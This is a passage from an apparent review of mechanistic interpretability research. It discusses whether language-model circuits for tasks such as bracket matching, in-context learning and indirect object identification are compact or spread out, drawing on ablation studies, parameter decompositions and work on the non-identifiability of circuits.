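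These descriptions do not have to conflict, since many neurons with simple response patterns could together carry out one rotation. But then the computation would be spread across neurons and still be fairly compact when described in terms of directions. The bag of heuristics is good evidence that many neurons take part in arithmetic, but weaker evidence that there is no simpler account of what they do.

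### A large circuit for in-context learning

Unfinished localisation is a less plausible explanation when a thorough search still finds a large circuit. Gao and Gao (2026) describe such a case in detail in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, which examines how language models classify sentences from examples in the prompt. Each example pairs a sentence with an arbitrary label, such as `foo` for praise and `bar` for a complaint, and the model must then label one more sentence. They worked mainly on Qwen3-4B, which has 1,152 attention heads, and repeated many of the tests on SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B.

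The mechanism works like a lookup table inside the prompt. About twenty "writer" heads in the middle layers copy the class of each example sentence to the position of its label. At the end of the prompt, about ninety "reader" heads attend to the labels whose class matches the new sentence and copy those labels forward. Heads in the last six layers help turn the result into logits. About two dozen "brake" heads push against whichever label came last, which reduces a bias towards recent examples.

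Gao and Gao scored the model by its margin, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one, in nats. One nat is a factor of about 2.7 in relative probability. Mean-ablating any single head lowered the margin by at most 0.14 nats, and mean-ablating any single reader lowered it by at most 0.09. Ablating twenty readers together lowered it by 0.74 nats, while ablating twenty random heads from the same layers raised it by 0.02. The readers therefore matter as a group, even though no single reader is necessary.

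One possible reason for having so many readers is that a single head can't tell the classes apart. The attention patterns count against this, because individual readers already attend more to matching labels. Gao and Gao instead point to the strength of each head's output. No head directly adds more than 0.2 nats to the answer, so a margin of 1.3 nats, if it comes from the heads' direct contributions, needs at least:

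1.3 / 0.2 = 6.5, or seven heads

This bound is not conclusive. The figure of 0.2 is the largest contribution they measured in a trained model, and the architecture does not fix it, so another model might have learned heads with stronger outputs. Seven heads is also far fewer than the model uses. When Gao and Gao changed the class of the new sentence, 14 heads carried half of the resulting change in the answer, and 46 carried 80%.

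They also tested the explanation directly. If the readers were numerous only because each one is weak, a few amplified readers should be able to replace the rest. On prompts with rare words as labels, ablating seventeen of the twenty readers lowered the margin by 0.89 nats. Multiplying the output of the remaining three by four reduced this loss only to 0.46 nats, and multiplying it by eight made the loss worse. The seventeen must therefore supply something the three lack. This is better evidence for a distributed computation than the bound, because it counts against the readers being interchangeable copies.

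An experiment on the writers also supports this view, since spreading the work over several layers made the computation more effective in this experiment. Gao and Gao added the class information to SmolLM3-3B by hand, on prompts where the model does not connect sentences with labels by itself. Adding it at one layer raised the margin by 0.37 nats, while splitting the same total amount over four layers raised it by 0.56. With twice the total amount, the gains were 0.20 nats at one layer and 0.69 over four. Gao and Gao suggest that later layers reshape what earlier ones write, so information added all at once is not reshaped in the same way.

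The large circuit performs well in some respects when the other heads are ablated. Gao and Gao kept a chosen set of heads and applied resample ablation to all the others. The set began with 67 named heads and grew to 79 after further screening. With 79 heads, the margin fell from 0.55 to 0.27 nats on one kind of label and from 1.14 to 0.67 on another, so the circuit kept about half of the margin on the first and about three fifths on the second. Keeping random sets of about the same size did no better than keeping no heads.

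When they later tested labels with meanings of their own, such as `animal` and `food`, they found another 110 heads that mattered. The resulting set of 189, about one head in six, did better than the intact model on the original prompts, raising the two margins by 0.89 and 1.26 nats. Gao and Gao attribute the rise to leaving out the other heads, which on balance lower the margins. But a faithful circuit should match the model, and exceeding the model's performance is also an error by the measure that Wang and colleagues introduced.

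The ablation also applied only at the last position of the prompt, where the model gives its answer. Earlier positions, including those where the writers store the classes, ran normally. The test therefore supports the list of heads that read the stored information, but is weaker evidence about how many heads it takes to store it. The growth from 67 heads to 189 is also consistent with the view that localisation was unfinished, although here further searching made the circuit larger.

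Some steps in the same model are much more compact. In Qwen3-4B, two heads account for 40% of the effect of changing the new sentence's class, while in the other two models many heads share that step. All three models perform the same task, so the difference must come from the models. Gao and Gao leave open why training spread the work as it did.

### Two tasks with the same number of states

If the number of variables determined how far a circuit spreads, two tasks with the same number of variables should give similar circuits. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) offer a close comparison. They fine-tuned the language model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a sequence of moves among eight states and write the state after each move.

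Each state consists of two visible bits and one hidden bit. Every move flips one visible bit, so the order of the moves affects only the hidden bit. The rule for updating the hidden bit comes from one of two mathematical groups with eight elements, the quaternion group Q8 or the dihedral group D8. One particular move returns the system to its starting state when made twice in D8, but must be made four times in Q8. The two tasks have the same number of states and the same visible behaviour.

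To find the components that update the hidden bit, Shih and colleagues first changed the bit's internal value at layer 12 without changing the written text. The model then applied the next move to the edited state in 80% of cases for Q8 and 91% for D8, compared with about 2% after random edits of the same size. Their score is the share of answers that follow the edited state minus the share that follow the original one. They then ablated 38 candidates, mostly attention connections from one token position to another, one at a time and measured how far the score fell.

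| | Q8 | D8 |
|---|---|---|
| Score before ablation | 0.595 | 0.825 |
| Fall from the strongest single candidate | 94% | 24% |
| Fall from a fixed set of four connections | not needed | 68.7% |
| Directions needed to edit the hidden bit | 1 | 2 |
| Accuracy of a probe for the next hidden bit before fine-tuning (chance is 0.5) | 0.535 | 0.748 |

An attention connection in layer 22 was the strongest candidate in both tasks. In Q8 it carried almost the whole update, and the next candidate removed only 15% of the score. In D8 no single candidate carried nearly as much of the update. The hidden bit takes up only one or two directions in both models, so a network can store a variable compactly and still update it through a more distributed route.

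Shih and colleagues set their thresholds before scoring. For a component to count as a single localised mediator, removing it had to lower the score by at least 80%, while removing a matched control could lower it by no more than 20%. Restoring the component had to recover at least 70% of the loss, and the model's ordinary behaviour had to remain intact. For a set of components, a fall of at least 70% counted as strong evidence of a distributed route, and a fall of 40–70% as partial evidence. Q8 easily passed the test for a single mediator. D8 just missed the threshold for strong evidence, so they classed it as partial. The cut-offs are conventions, but 94% and 24% are far enough apart that any reasonable cut-offs would separate them.

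Both versions started from the same pretrained model and used the same fine-tuning settings and 11,346 training examples. But before fine-tuning, a probe could partly recover the next hidden bit for D8 and was close to chance for Q8. Fine-tuning on D8 may have built on mechanisms that already existed and were scattered, while fine-tuning on Q8 had to create a route almost from nothing. The difference in spread could therefore come from what the pretrained model already contained rather than from the group's rule. Shih and colleagues repeated the editing experiment in a second model, Mistral-7B, but did not look for the update route there.

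The D8 route may also be less distributed than it appears. Ablating the layer 23 connection alone lowered the score by only 0.069, but ablating it after the other three lowered the score by a further 0.258, so single ablations understate its role. Shih and colleagues also compared their chosen set with 1,000 random sets of four connections. The chosen set had a larger effect than 99.6% of them, but the largest random effect was 1.022, against 0.532 for the chosen set. They did not claim to have found the four most damaging connections. A different small set might account for more of the update, though it would also have to pass the control and restoration tests.

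## The view that localisation is unfinished

Before searching for a circuit, a researcher has to decide what counts as a unit, which prompts to average over, and whether to check the result against other tasks. A poor choice on any of these can make a compact mechanism look spread out. The units may not line up with the parts of the computation, the prompts may draw on several small mechanisms, or the circuit may include components that the model needs for every task. All three happen in practice, but it is less clear how much of the reported spread they explain.

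### Units that cut across the computation

Suppose a network represents two features, f₁ and f₂, but its two neurons hold a version rotated by 45 degrees:

n₁ = (f₁ − f₂) / √2

n₂ = (f₁ + f₂) / √2

When the first feature has the value 1 and the second is 0, both neurons have an activation of about 0.71. A later layer can recover the first feature by computing (n₁ + n₂) / √2, which gives 1. If an experimenter sets either neuron to zero, the result falls to 0.5, so each neuron appears to carry half of the feature. Removing the direction f₁ would reduce the result to 0, showing that this single direction carries the whole feature. If the same feature were spread evenly across 1,000 neurons, removing any one of them would lower the result by only 0.1%, and an experimenter testing one neuron at a time would conclude that the circuit is very diffuse.

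The residual stream allows this kind of rotation, because the weights that read from it and write to it can compensate. But each neuron inside an MLP passes its input through a nonlinear function separately, so rotating the neurons would change what the MLP computes. As a result, training may tend to line features up with individual neurons.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, measured how much the choice of units affects circuit size. They studied subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, where the model should continue "The parents" with "are" rather than "is". An MLP computes the activations of its neurons, then multiplies them by a matrix to produce the vector it adds to the residual stream. Earlier comparisons had used the coordinates of that output vector as units. Using the neuron activations instead gave circuits about 100 times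 smaller.

They then scored each unit with relevance patching instead of the common method, integrated gradients. Integrated gradients estimates a unit's effect from gradients at several points between two inputs. Relevance patching uses linear approximations of the model's nonlinear steps and needs only one backward pass. With this method, about 200 neurons were enough for almost perfect faithfulness, and ablating them removed almost all of the behaviour. This matched the circuits they built from sparse autoencoders, networks that learn a large dictionary of features and rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few of them.

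Two decisions about method had therefore made the neuron circuits look far denser than they needed to be, while the model and the task stayed the same. This strongly supports the view that localisation is unfinished. It also weakens the common explanation that searches fail because neurons are hopeless units and only a learned dictionary will work.

The result comes from a simple task, agreement in short templated sentences, and the connections between the neurons were much less sparse than the neurons. Circuits that kept over 80% of the behaviour needed about 100,000 connections. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Arora and colleagues traced 257 neurons, then picked out by hand 23 whose descriptions fitted the steps of the reasoning. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

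### Splitting a weight matrix into sparse paths

Attention layers have no neurons of this kind. Some researchers therefore look for units in the weight matrices, which attention layers and MLPs both have. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate a weight matrix W by the product of two sparse matrices, A and B:

W ≈ AB = (column 1 of A)(row 1 of B) + (column 2 of A)(row 2 of B) + …

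Each term in the sum is a unit that reads from the few input coordinates where its column of A is nonzero and writes to the few output coordinates where its row of B is nonzero. An experimenter can ablate a unit by holding its activation at its average, which leaves the other terms unchanged.

Yan and colleagues applied this to one MLP output matrix in GPT-2 small and searched for circuits on four tasks, including indirect object identification. They compared the results with circuits from two methods that train a replacement for the matrix, after making sure all the replacements predicted text about equally well. The sparse paths reached the same levels of sufficiency and necessity with substantially fewer active connections. The pattern held for a matrix in Qwen3.5-27B, a much larger model.

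They also checked whether any factorisation would do as well. Singular value decomposition, a standard way of splitting a matrix into ranked terms, reproduces W exactly, and so does a factorisation based on random perpendicular directions. Both needed more connections than the sparse version, so introducing new units doesn't by itself explain the reduction. But counting connections inherently favours the sparse version. The GPT-2 matrix has 3,072 inputs and 768 outputs, so every unit of a dense factorisation uses 3,840 connections, however few units the task needs.

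Replacing a single matrix also leaves the rest of the network unchanged. When Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices, the approximation errors accumulated, and the researchers had to retrain the nonzero values to reduce the loss from 3.90 to 3.44. The resulting units describe a slightly different network from the original. The units are not fully independent either. Those that feed into an MLP's nonlinear step interact there, so the effect of removing one depends on which others are present.

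### Adversarial parameter decomposition

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* splits up a whole network at once and applies a harsher test of which pieces matter. A team led by researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, developed the method and tried it on a small language model they had trained. The model has four layers, six attention heads per layer and 67 million parameters.

The method starts by writing each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

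W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + remainder

Each piece measures how far the input points along its vector v and writes that amount along its vector u. A matrix can have more pieces than it has rows or columns, so the pieces can match features in superposition. The remainder is the difference between the original matrix and the sum of the pieces, and a penalty during training keeps it small.

A second network then estimates the importance of each piece at each token position, from 0 to 1. If the estimate is g, training multiplies the piece by some factor between g and 1 and compares the altered model's predictions with the original's. A piece therefore stays at full strength if its importance is 1. If its importance is 0, it may stay, shrink or disappear, and the predictions should hardly change.

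Training picks some of the factors at random and others adversarially, using gradient ascent to damage the predictions as much as possible. Two further penalties push the importance estimates down and favour pieces that matter on few inputs. Together, these pressures should produce many specialised pieces, with only a few in use at a time.

This standard is stricter than ablating everything outside a circuit at once. Suppose one piece raises the logit of an answer by 2 and another lowers it by 2. Removing both does not change the logit, so an ordinary search could leave both out of the circuit. But removing only one does change it, so both count as important under adversarial parameter decomposition.

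The team split the model's 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 pieces, about 10,000 of which were ever used. On average, 205 mattered at any one token position. Most of the pieces that help determine where a layer attends had some weight in all six of its heads, so a researcher searching head by head could mistake one operation for six weak ones. The team treats these weights as only indirect evidence, because a piece can have weight in a head without doing anything important there.

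The decomposition is far from exact. Scaling each piece by its estimated importance raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.99, about what the original model had achieved after 9.4% of its training. The adversarial test also depends on how long the adversary searches, so pieces that look unimportant under a short search can matter a great deal under a longer one. The KL divergence, a standard measure of how much the altered predictions differed from the original ones, was 0.83 after 20 steps of optimisation and 25 after 160.

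To study a single prediction, the team keeps the pieces fixed and fits new importance estimates for that prompt alone. In "The princess lost her crown", the full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". The team searched for the pieces behind this prediction twice, once with the adversary and once without. The table gives the probability of "her" when the pieces in each resulting graph stay and the rest change in different ways.

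| Treatment of the other pieces | Graph found without the adversary (6 pieces) | Graph found with the adversary (150 pieces) |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled down to their estimated importance | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Scaled at random | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Scaled to do the most damage | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The six pieces form two pathways. One carries the information that "princess" is female to the next position, and the other responds to the verb "lost" and makes a pronoun more likely. They still work when the sentence begins with "The lady" instead, but they fail completely against the adversary because they don't suppress the parts of the network that favour other words.

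In this comparison, the stricter search made the circuit 25 times larger. This complicates the case for unfinished localisation, which usually assumes that a better search would turn a large circuit into a small one. A small circuit can also be an artefact of the method. The team expects the same problem wherever researchers select a circuit without testing it against adversarial ablations, which would include many existing studies.

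### Closing an angle bracket

The team's bracket example is the prompt `< u , v >`. After `v`, the model gives `>` a probability of 0.547. The graph for this prediction, found with the adversary, has 158 pieces. Most of them seem to specialise in closing delimiters, and some specifically in angle brackets.

The pieces work together across positions and layers. Attention in layers 1, 2 and 3 carries information about the opening bracket to the position of `v`. In layer 1, one kind of attention generally moves information forward from the preceding token, and another moves it forward from formatting boundaries. MLP pieces at the position of `v` then turn the information into a prediction. The two MLP pieces with the largest direct effects on `>` write the outputs of the MLPs in layers 2 and 3.

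| Pieces removed from the full model | Probability of `>` |
|---|---|
| None | 0.547 |
| The main piece in the layer 2 MLP | 0.243 |
| The main piece in the layer 3 MLP | 0.158 |
| Both MLP pieces | 0.046 |
| All layer 1 attention-output pieces, at the position of `v` | 0.015 |

Removing the two MLP pieces cuts the probability of `>` by more than 90%, and much of that probability moves to other delimiters, such as `)`. These pieces therefore seem to supply the type of bracket, while the information that something is open survives elsewhere. Removing the layer 1 attention pieces does more general damage, and the model's top prediction becomes the end-of-text marker.

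The same graph has two pieces with large effects and many with smaller ones, so whether the mechanism looks compact or diffuse depends on whether a researcher counts only the largest effects or everything that can matter. The removals show that the two MLP pieces are necessary, but not that they are sufficient, since they depend on information from attention. The example also comes from one prompt in a small model that gives the right answer a probability only slightly above one half.

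The count of 158 is high partly because the pieces are small. In this model, an attention piece consists of 1,536 numbers and an MLP piece of 3,840, so 158 pieces contain between about 240,000 and 610,000 numbers. A single attention head has about 393,000 parameters and a single MLP block about 4.7 million. By parameter count, the whole bracket graph is about the size of one or two heads. A search that could remove only whole heads and whole MLPs could not have isolated it.

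### Whether a new basis only moves the complexity

A serious objection to this view is that a researcher who is free to choose new units for every task can make any circuit look small. For any single activation vector, they can choose a basis whose first axis lies along it, so that only one unit is active. The complexity has only moved into the definition of the units. Attention heads come with the architecture, but someone has to specify the numbers in each of the 158 bracket pieces.

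One reply is to fix the dictionary before choosing a task and check whether its size reflects the model. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the Goodfire team ran the decomposition with half, twice and four times the original number of available pieces, and the number in use stayed roughly constant. Transcoders, which replace MLPs with learned, sparsely active units, used more units as their dictionaries grew, mainly by splitting broad features into narrow ones. If the new basis were simply absorbing complexity, the decomposition should also have used more pieces as more became available.

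This answers only part of the objection. A trained network estimates which pieces matter at each position, and the graphs for individual prompts depend on a further round of fitting. Some of the complexity may have moved into these estimates. The neuron circuits that Arora and colleagues found are easier to defend because they use no learned dictionary.

Even if the basis is right, finding a simple direction for a variable does not localise the computation that produces it. In Pythia-1B, Ji and colleagues found the contents of the bracket stack in 24 directions, but eight components wrote to those directions. The wrong-units explanation would be much less convincing if circuits stayed large in several sets of units fixed in advance, and if the small circuits that researchers did find failed under stricter ablations.

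### Averages over different mechanisms

Most searches average each component's effect over a dataset, which assumes that the model handles all the prompts in the same way. Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of prompt and the model uses a separate set of five components for each kind, with each component contributing a fifth of the answer. Averaged over the dataset, 50 components will each seem to contribute 2%, so the circuit looks diffuse even though no prompt uses more than five of them.

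Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) created this situation on purpose in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* by mixing addition problems with entity-binding prompts, which list the items in several boxes and then ask what one box contains. They then extracted circuits from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each containing the top 5% of the model's connections. A circuit with a faithfulness of 1 matches the full model, and one with a negative score does worse than the model with every connection ablated.

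| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The separate circuits for addition and entity binding do not work on each other's prompts, but the circuit from the mixed dataset works on both. Of its connections, 28% are in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. It is largely a combination of two mechanisms, which one could not tell from its high faithfulness.

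All three circuits are the same size, however, so the experiment does not show that mixing makes circuits bigger. The mixed circuit shares only 43% of its connections with the addition circuit, yet it is just as faithful on addition. Much of the addition circuit therefore seems unnecessary, at least when the mixed circuit's other connections are present.

The same thing can happen within a task. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 versions of four tasks, changing the wording, complexity or subject matter, and checked whether a circuit found on one version worked on another. They tested 136 pairs of versions across three models. Each circuit worked on the other version in 43 pairs, only one of the two did in 86, and neither did in 7. For entity binding in Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for prompts about the first item in the list scored 0.93 on those prompts but 0.27 on prompts about the eighth.

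The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the clearest sign of separate mechanisms. A one-way failure is harder to interpret, because one version may use everything the other does and a little more, or the two mechanisms may overlap only in part.

If mixing is the problem, sorting the prompts first should help. Rai and colleagues scored every connection on every prompt, grouped prompts with similar score patterns and searched for a circuit in each group separately. The groups separated different tasks perfectly. They also largely separated the versions in the seven clearest pairs, but the resulting circuits showed a clear division of labour in only four of those pairs, compared with two for random groups. For all the other pairs, the sorted groups were no more consistently structured than random ones. This counts against mixing as a general explanation, although the sorting method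 may be too crude to detect subtle differences.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) avoids averaging across prompts by tracing each one separately. The method starts with the attention heads that directly affect the answer and works backwards. For each head, it finds a small set of signals whose removal would stop the head from attending where it does. A signal is the output of one earlier component along one direction that the head responds to. The method then repeats this step for the heads that sent those signals, using a single run of the model.

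Their test case was again the indirect object task. In the sentence about Mary and John, the name that the model should output comes first, and swapping the first two names puts it second. In GPT-2 small, the traces formed two clean clusters, one for each order. In Pythia-160M, they formed more clusters, each smaller, that followed the wording of the sentence.

One of the Name Mover Heads in GPT-2, head 9 in layer 9, works whether the right name comes first or second, but it receives different signals in each case. When the name comes second, four earlier heads mark it as the second item in a pair. When the name comes first, the head relies on more general cues about repetition and parallel structure. A language model wrote these descriptions, so they are only suggestive.

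Franco and colleagues therefore found real differences between prompts that an average would hide, but much of the difference is in the signals rather than the components. Sorting the prompts would give a more precise account of what a head does, though it might not remove many heads from the circuit. Each trace explains a single prompt, yet the average trace for this task in GPT-2 small still has 85 nodes. That count includes heads, MLPs and token embeddings, so it is not comparable with the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues found. It may also be too low, because the method does not trace what caused an MLP to send its signal.

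Mixing different prompts together probably explains some of the spread in bracket matching. In the study of code parentheses, most of CodeLlama's reliable heads were reliable for only one number of closing parentheses. An average over all the prompts would combine these partly separate groups of heads. But the angle-bracket graph comes from a single prompt, so averaging cannot explain its 158 pieces. If traces of single bracket prompts were generally as large as the circuit for the whole dataset, mixing would not be the main cause of the spread.

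### Machinery that every task uses

Some components may appear in a bracket-matching circuit because the model needs them for every task. If an early MLP converts tokens into a form that all later layers rely on, ablating it will damage bracket matching, arithmetic and translation alike. Ablation would then show that the MLP is necessary for each of these tasks, even though it has no special role in any of them.

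Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, looked for this effect in five models on six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic, indirect objects and school science questions. For each example, they selected the 10% of units with the highest scores. They defined a task's circuit as the units selected in at least half of 1,000 examples. They measured consistency as the share of an example's selected units that belonged to the task's circuit. To measure specificity, they compared the drop in a task's accuracy when they ablated its own circuit with the average drop when they ablated the circuits of other tasks.

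| Units | Scoring method | Consistency (median) | Extra loss from ablating the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | Integrated gradients | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | Relevance patching | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons | Integrated gradients | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| MLP neurons | Relevance patching | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

When the units were heads and MLP blocks, the circuits were stable from one example to the next, but ablating a task's own circuit reduced performance on that task hardly more than ablating another task's circuit. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components. Fourteen of these were MLP blocks, which make up only about 4% of the model's components. One of the three shared heads mostly attends to the start of the text, a common pattern with no obvious link to any task.

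Changing the scoring method also changed a circuit more than changing the task did. For the same task, the circuits from the two methods had an average overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical and 0 means nothing in common. With integrated gradients, circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. This difference is a good reason to doubt that a list of heads and MLPs describes how the model performs a particular task.

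If components shared between tasks fully explained why circuits are spread out, excluding them should leave a small circuit specific to each task. Li and Subramani tried this, using only components that appeared in every example's circuit. It worked for addition, where ablating the components exclusive to that task removed 95% of its accuracy and 25% of the accuracy on other tasks. For each remaining task, ablating the exclusive components either damaged other tasks about as much as that task or more, or did little damage to that task. Some of these components may have been included because of noise in the scoring, and others may contribute to the task but depend on the shared components.

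Smaller units were more specific but less consistent. Neurons may have been less consistent partly because the circuits were so large. Each circuit included 10% of the model's neurons, or at least 22,900, whereas Arora and colleagues needed about 200, so many neurons on each example's list may have mattered very little. But neurons remained much less consistent than heads and MLPs even when Li and Subramani took only the top 1%. In Gemma-2-2B, features from sparse autoencoders were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

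Li and Subramani also raise an objection to treating shared components as clutter. A model may learn general operations, such as retrieving an earlier item, and use them for many tasks. These operations would then be part of how it matches brackets, and an account that left them out would be incomplete.

Ten of the 26 components in the Pythia-1B bracket circuit are MLPs, the type that appears often in the shared sets. Several of those MLPs are among the eight components that update the stack, and accuracy collapsed when Ji and colleagues removed the stack directions from all eight. These MLPs carry bracket information whether or not other tasks also use them. The eight heads in layer 0 are better candidates for general machinery, because replacing their outputs with averages hurt performance only slightly on synthetic strings. Ablating each part of the circuit on unrelated tasks would show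 how much of it is general. If ablating most of the 26 components hurt bracket matching far more than any other task, shared machinery could not explain why the circuit is spread out.

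## The view that there is no single circuit to find

The two readings so far differ on how many components belong to the bracket circuit, but both rest on the assumption that there is one circuit with one boundary. Chen and colleagues call this assumption the functional anisotropy hypothesis. It holds that each ability of a language model has a single mechanism, or nearly so, which the network's structure sets apart from any alternative. If the hypothesis is false, two careful researchers could find different circuits for the same behaviour in the same model without either being wrong.

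Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, borrow the term "identifiable" from statistics for this problem. An explanation is identifiable if only one explanation can pass a fixed set of tests. They count two explanations as incompatible if the two propose different algorithms for the same behaviour or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

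Different networks can use different circuits for the same task, or a single network can contain several circuits that all qualify. Only the second case puts the circuit's boundary in doubt.

### Different solutions to the same bracket task

In the two-layer construction by Yao and colleagues, the second layer attends to the most recent unclosed opening bracket, much as a stack algorithm reads the top of its stack. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) proved in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* that a network can solve the task without attending this way.

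Their proof concerns two-layer transformers whose first layer passes on only the type and depth of each bracket. The second-layer head adds up one weighted vector for each token so far. Let u(open) and u(close) be the vectors from a matched pair, and let v be the sum of all the others. If an experimenter inserts n copies of the pair into the string, the total becomes:

v + n × (u(open) + u(close))

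The network then rescales this total to a fixed length. Unless the pair's two vectors cancel, the inserted pairs dominate the total as n grows, and v's share of the rescaled total shrinks to zero. But v contains the type of the last unclosed bracket, which determines the correct closing bracket however many matched pairs come after it. A network that is right at every length must therefore have u(open) + u(close) = 0.

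Wen and colleagues call this the balance condition and show that it is also sufficient, given a suitable MLP after the attention step. The condition allows many attention patterns, including one in which a head gives every token the same weight. With that pattern, the vectors for `[` and `]` in the string `( [ ] (` cancel, and the MLP can read off the type of the deeper remaining `(`. When Wen and colleagues trained networks with attention fixed to be uniform, accuracy was above 99%.

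Ordinary training also produced varied solutions. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer networks with one head per layer on Dyck(2, 4). All of them chose the right closing bracket at least 97% of the time, but most of their attention patterns did not look like a stack. The researchers measured variation by summing the squared differences between two networks' attention weights on the same string. Across 40 random seeds, the average was about 2.2, not far below the 2.85 for random patterns. It fell to 0.24 in one version where the first layer could supply only bracket type and depth, so much of the variation seems to depend on what the first layer can supply.

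Training can produce a stack-like solution, as it did in the networks of Sharma and colleagues, but the task does not require one. Which solution a network learns also affects how spread out the mechanism looks. In a network with uniform attention, hiding either bracket of a matched pair would leave the other uncancelled, so blocking attention to almost any position could do some damage.

Many of these networks had not fully learned to match brackets, since their accuracy dropped on strings about 16 times longer than those in training. A penalty for unbalanced pairs improved accuracy on these longer strings. Requiring good performance on long strings would rule out some solutions, but not uniform attention, which the proof allows at any length.

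### Many circuits in one small network

Méloux and colleagues looked for multiple circuits in a network small enough that they could test every possible circuit. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They ran each circuit on its own, with all other connections removed, and found 85 with perfect accuracy.

They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose output matched the neuron's activation. The circuits had an average of 536 consistent interpretations each, and more than 45,000 in total. They also started instead from two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps when they swapped values between runs. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 different placements.

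The count of 85 overstates the number of separate mechanisms, because a circuit and the same circuit with one useless extra connection count as two. XOR is also a very easy test because, apart from some random noise, there are only four possible inputs on which a circuit could fail. But the different logic-gate interpretations are harder to dismiss, because they describe different computations.

When Méloux and colleagues increased the width of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training the network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of interpretations, up to about four gates. A language model learns many more tasks than these networks but also has many more components, so these results do not show which effect would be larger at that scale.

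### Two nearly separate circuits in GPT-2

Chen and colleagues looked for the same problem in GPT-2 small, on the indirect-object task. Their units were the connections between components. Each connection e has a score l(e), which training adjusts, and a function σ turns the score into a number between 0 and 1 for how likely the circuit is to keep the connection. The search minimises a total of four penalties:

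loss = fidelity + λ₁ × sparsity + λ₂ × completeness + λ₃ × overlap

The fidelity term penalises a circuit that gets the answer wrong, and the sparsity term penalises a large one. The completeness term penalises a circuit if the rest of the network can still do the task without it. After finding a first circuit, Chen and colleagues added the overlap penalty to push the next search towards different connections. This penalty is the sum of σ(l(e)) over the connections in the first circuit, divided by the number of connections in the model.

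| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Share of the model's connections | 3.56% | 3.97% |
| Accuracy alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the rest of the network | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The two circuits share 96 of the 2,351 connections in their union, or 4.1%. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46. Chen and colleagues found similar pairs for eight other tasks and task variants, with overlaps of 5–11%. The circuits in each pair share many more components than connections, so they differ mainly in how information passes between components.

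Chen and colleagues argue that such circuits are active together when the model runs normally, unlike backup heads, which take over only after other heads fail. The last row of the table makes this doubtful. Removing circuit A leaves 1,193 of circuit B's 1,289 connections in place, yet the remaining network does no better than guessing between the two names. Either the 96 shared connections are essential to both circuits, or circuit B works only when the rest of the network is switched off. Either way, the intact model does not contain two complete and independent mechanisms.

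### The three-connection circuit

Chen and colleagues then ran the search 20 times. The circuits averaged about 930 connections, but only 11 connections appeared in all 20. They take this small intersection as evidence against a common core. However, those 11 connections alone achieved more than 90% accuracy, which suggests that they are a common core.

Chen and colleagues found three connections among the 11 that reached 86.7% accuracy. These form a chain from the input to the first MLP, then to head 7 in layer 10, and then to the output. Removing the chain from the circuits that contained it reduced their average accuracy to 52.3%. When Chen and colleagues excluded all three connections from the start of the search, they found no circuit above 80%.

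They still conclude that no single connection is indispensable, for two reasons. First, deleting any one of the three connections from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while deleting any two reduced it to about 31%. This is puzzling, because cutting a chain once should stop what passes along it. Second, they found accurate circuits without the chain when they treated the two orders of the names as separate tasks. But once the order is fixed, the right answer is always in the same position, so a circuit could succeed by position alone, without detecting which name occurs twice.

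The chain may also work differently from the intact model, producing the right answer through a head that lowers the right answer's logit in the full model. Wang and colleagues had identified this head, head 7 in layer 10, as one of the two Negative Name Movers. In the three-connection circuit, it receives information only through its value input, which determines what it copies. Nothing guides where it attends, so it should weight all tokens equally. Because it lowers the logits of the names it attends to, it would then lower the repeated name's logit most, leaving the right answer ahead.

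### What an optimised circuit can show

Two features of the method make this kind of result more likely. Chen and colleagues set pruned connections to zero, which gives the remaining components inputs they would never normally receive. They also use training to choose which connections to keep, so the search can adapt the circuit to these unusual inputs.

Wen and colleagues proved that setting some of a random transformer's weights to zero can, with high probability, turn it into a close approximation of any given target transformer. In their theorem, the random network has four times as many layers as the target and is somewhat wider. The random network had no mechanism for the task, so the pruning must have created one. Chen and colleagues had much less freedom, since they could remove only whole connections between the components of a trained model. But the theorem shows why a successful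 pruned network is evidence of what the parts can do, and not necessarily of how the intact network uses them.

Stricter training objectives also produce more similar circuits. Chen and colleagues repeated the indirect-object search with Edge Pruning, which replaces removed connections with activations from other inputs. The least similar pair of circuits shared 6.4% of their connections when trained only to choose the right name, and 34% when trained to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token. Some of the apparent variety therefore comes from too loose an objective, although 34% is still far from a single circuit.

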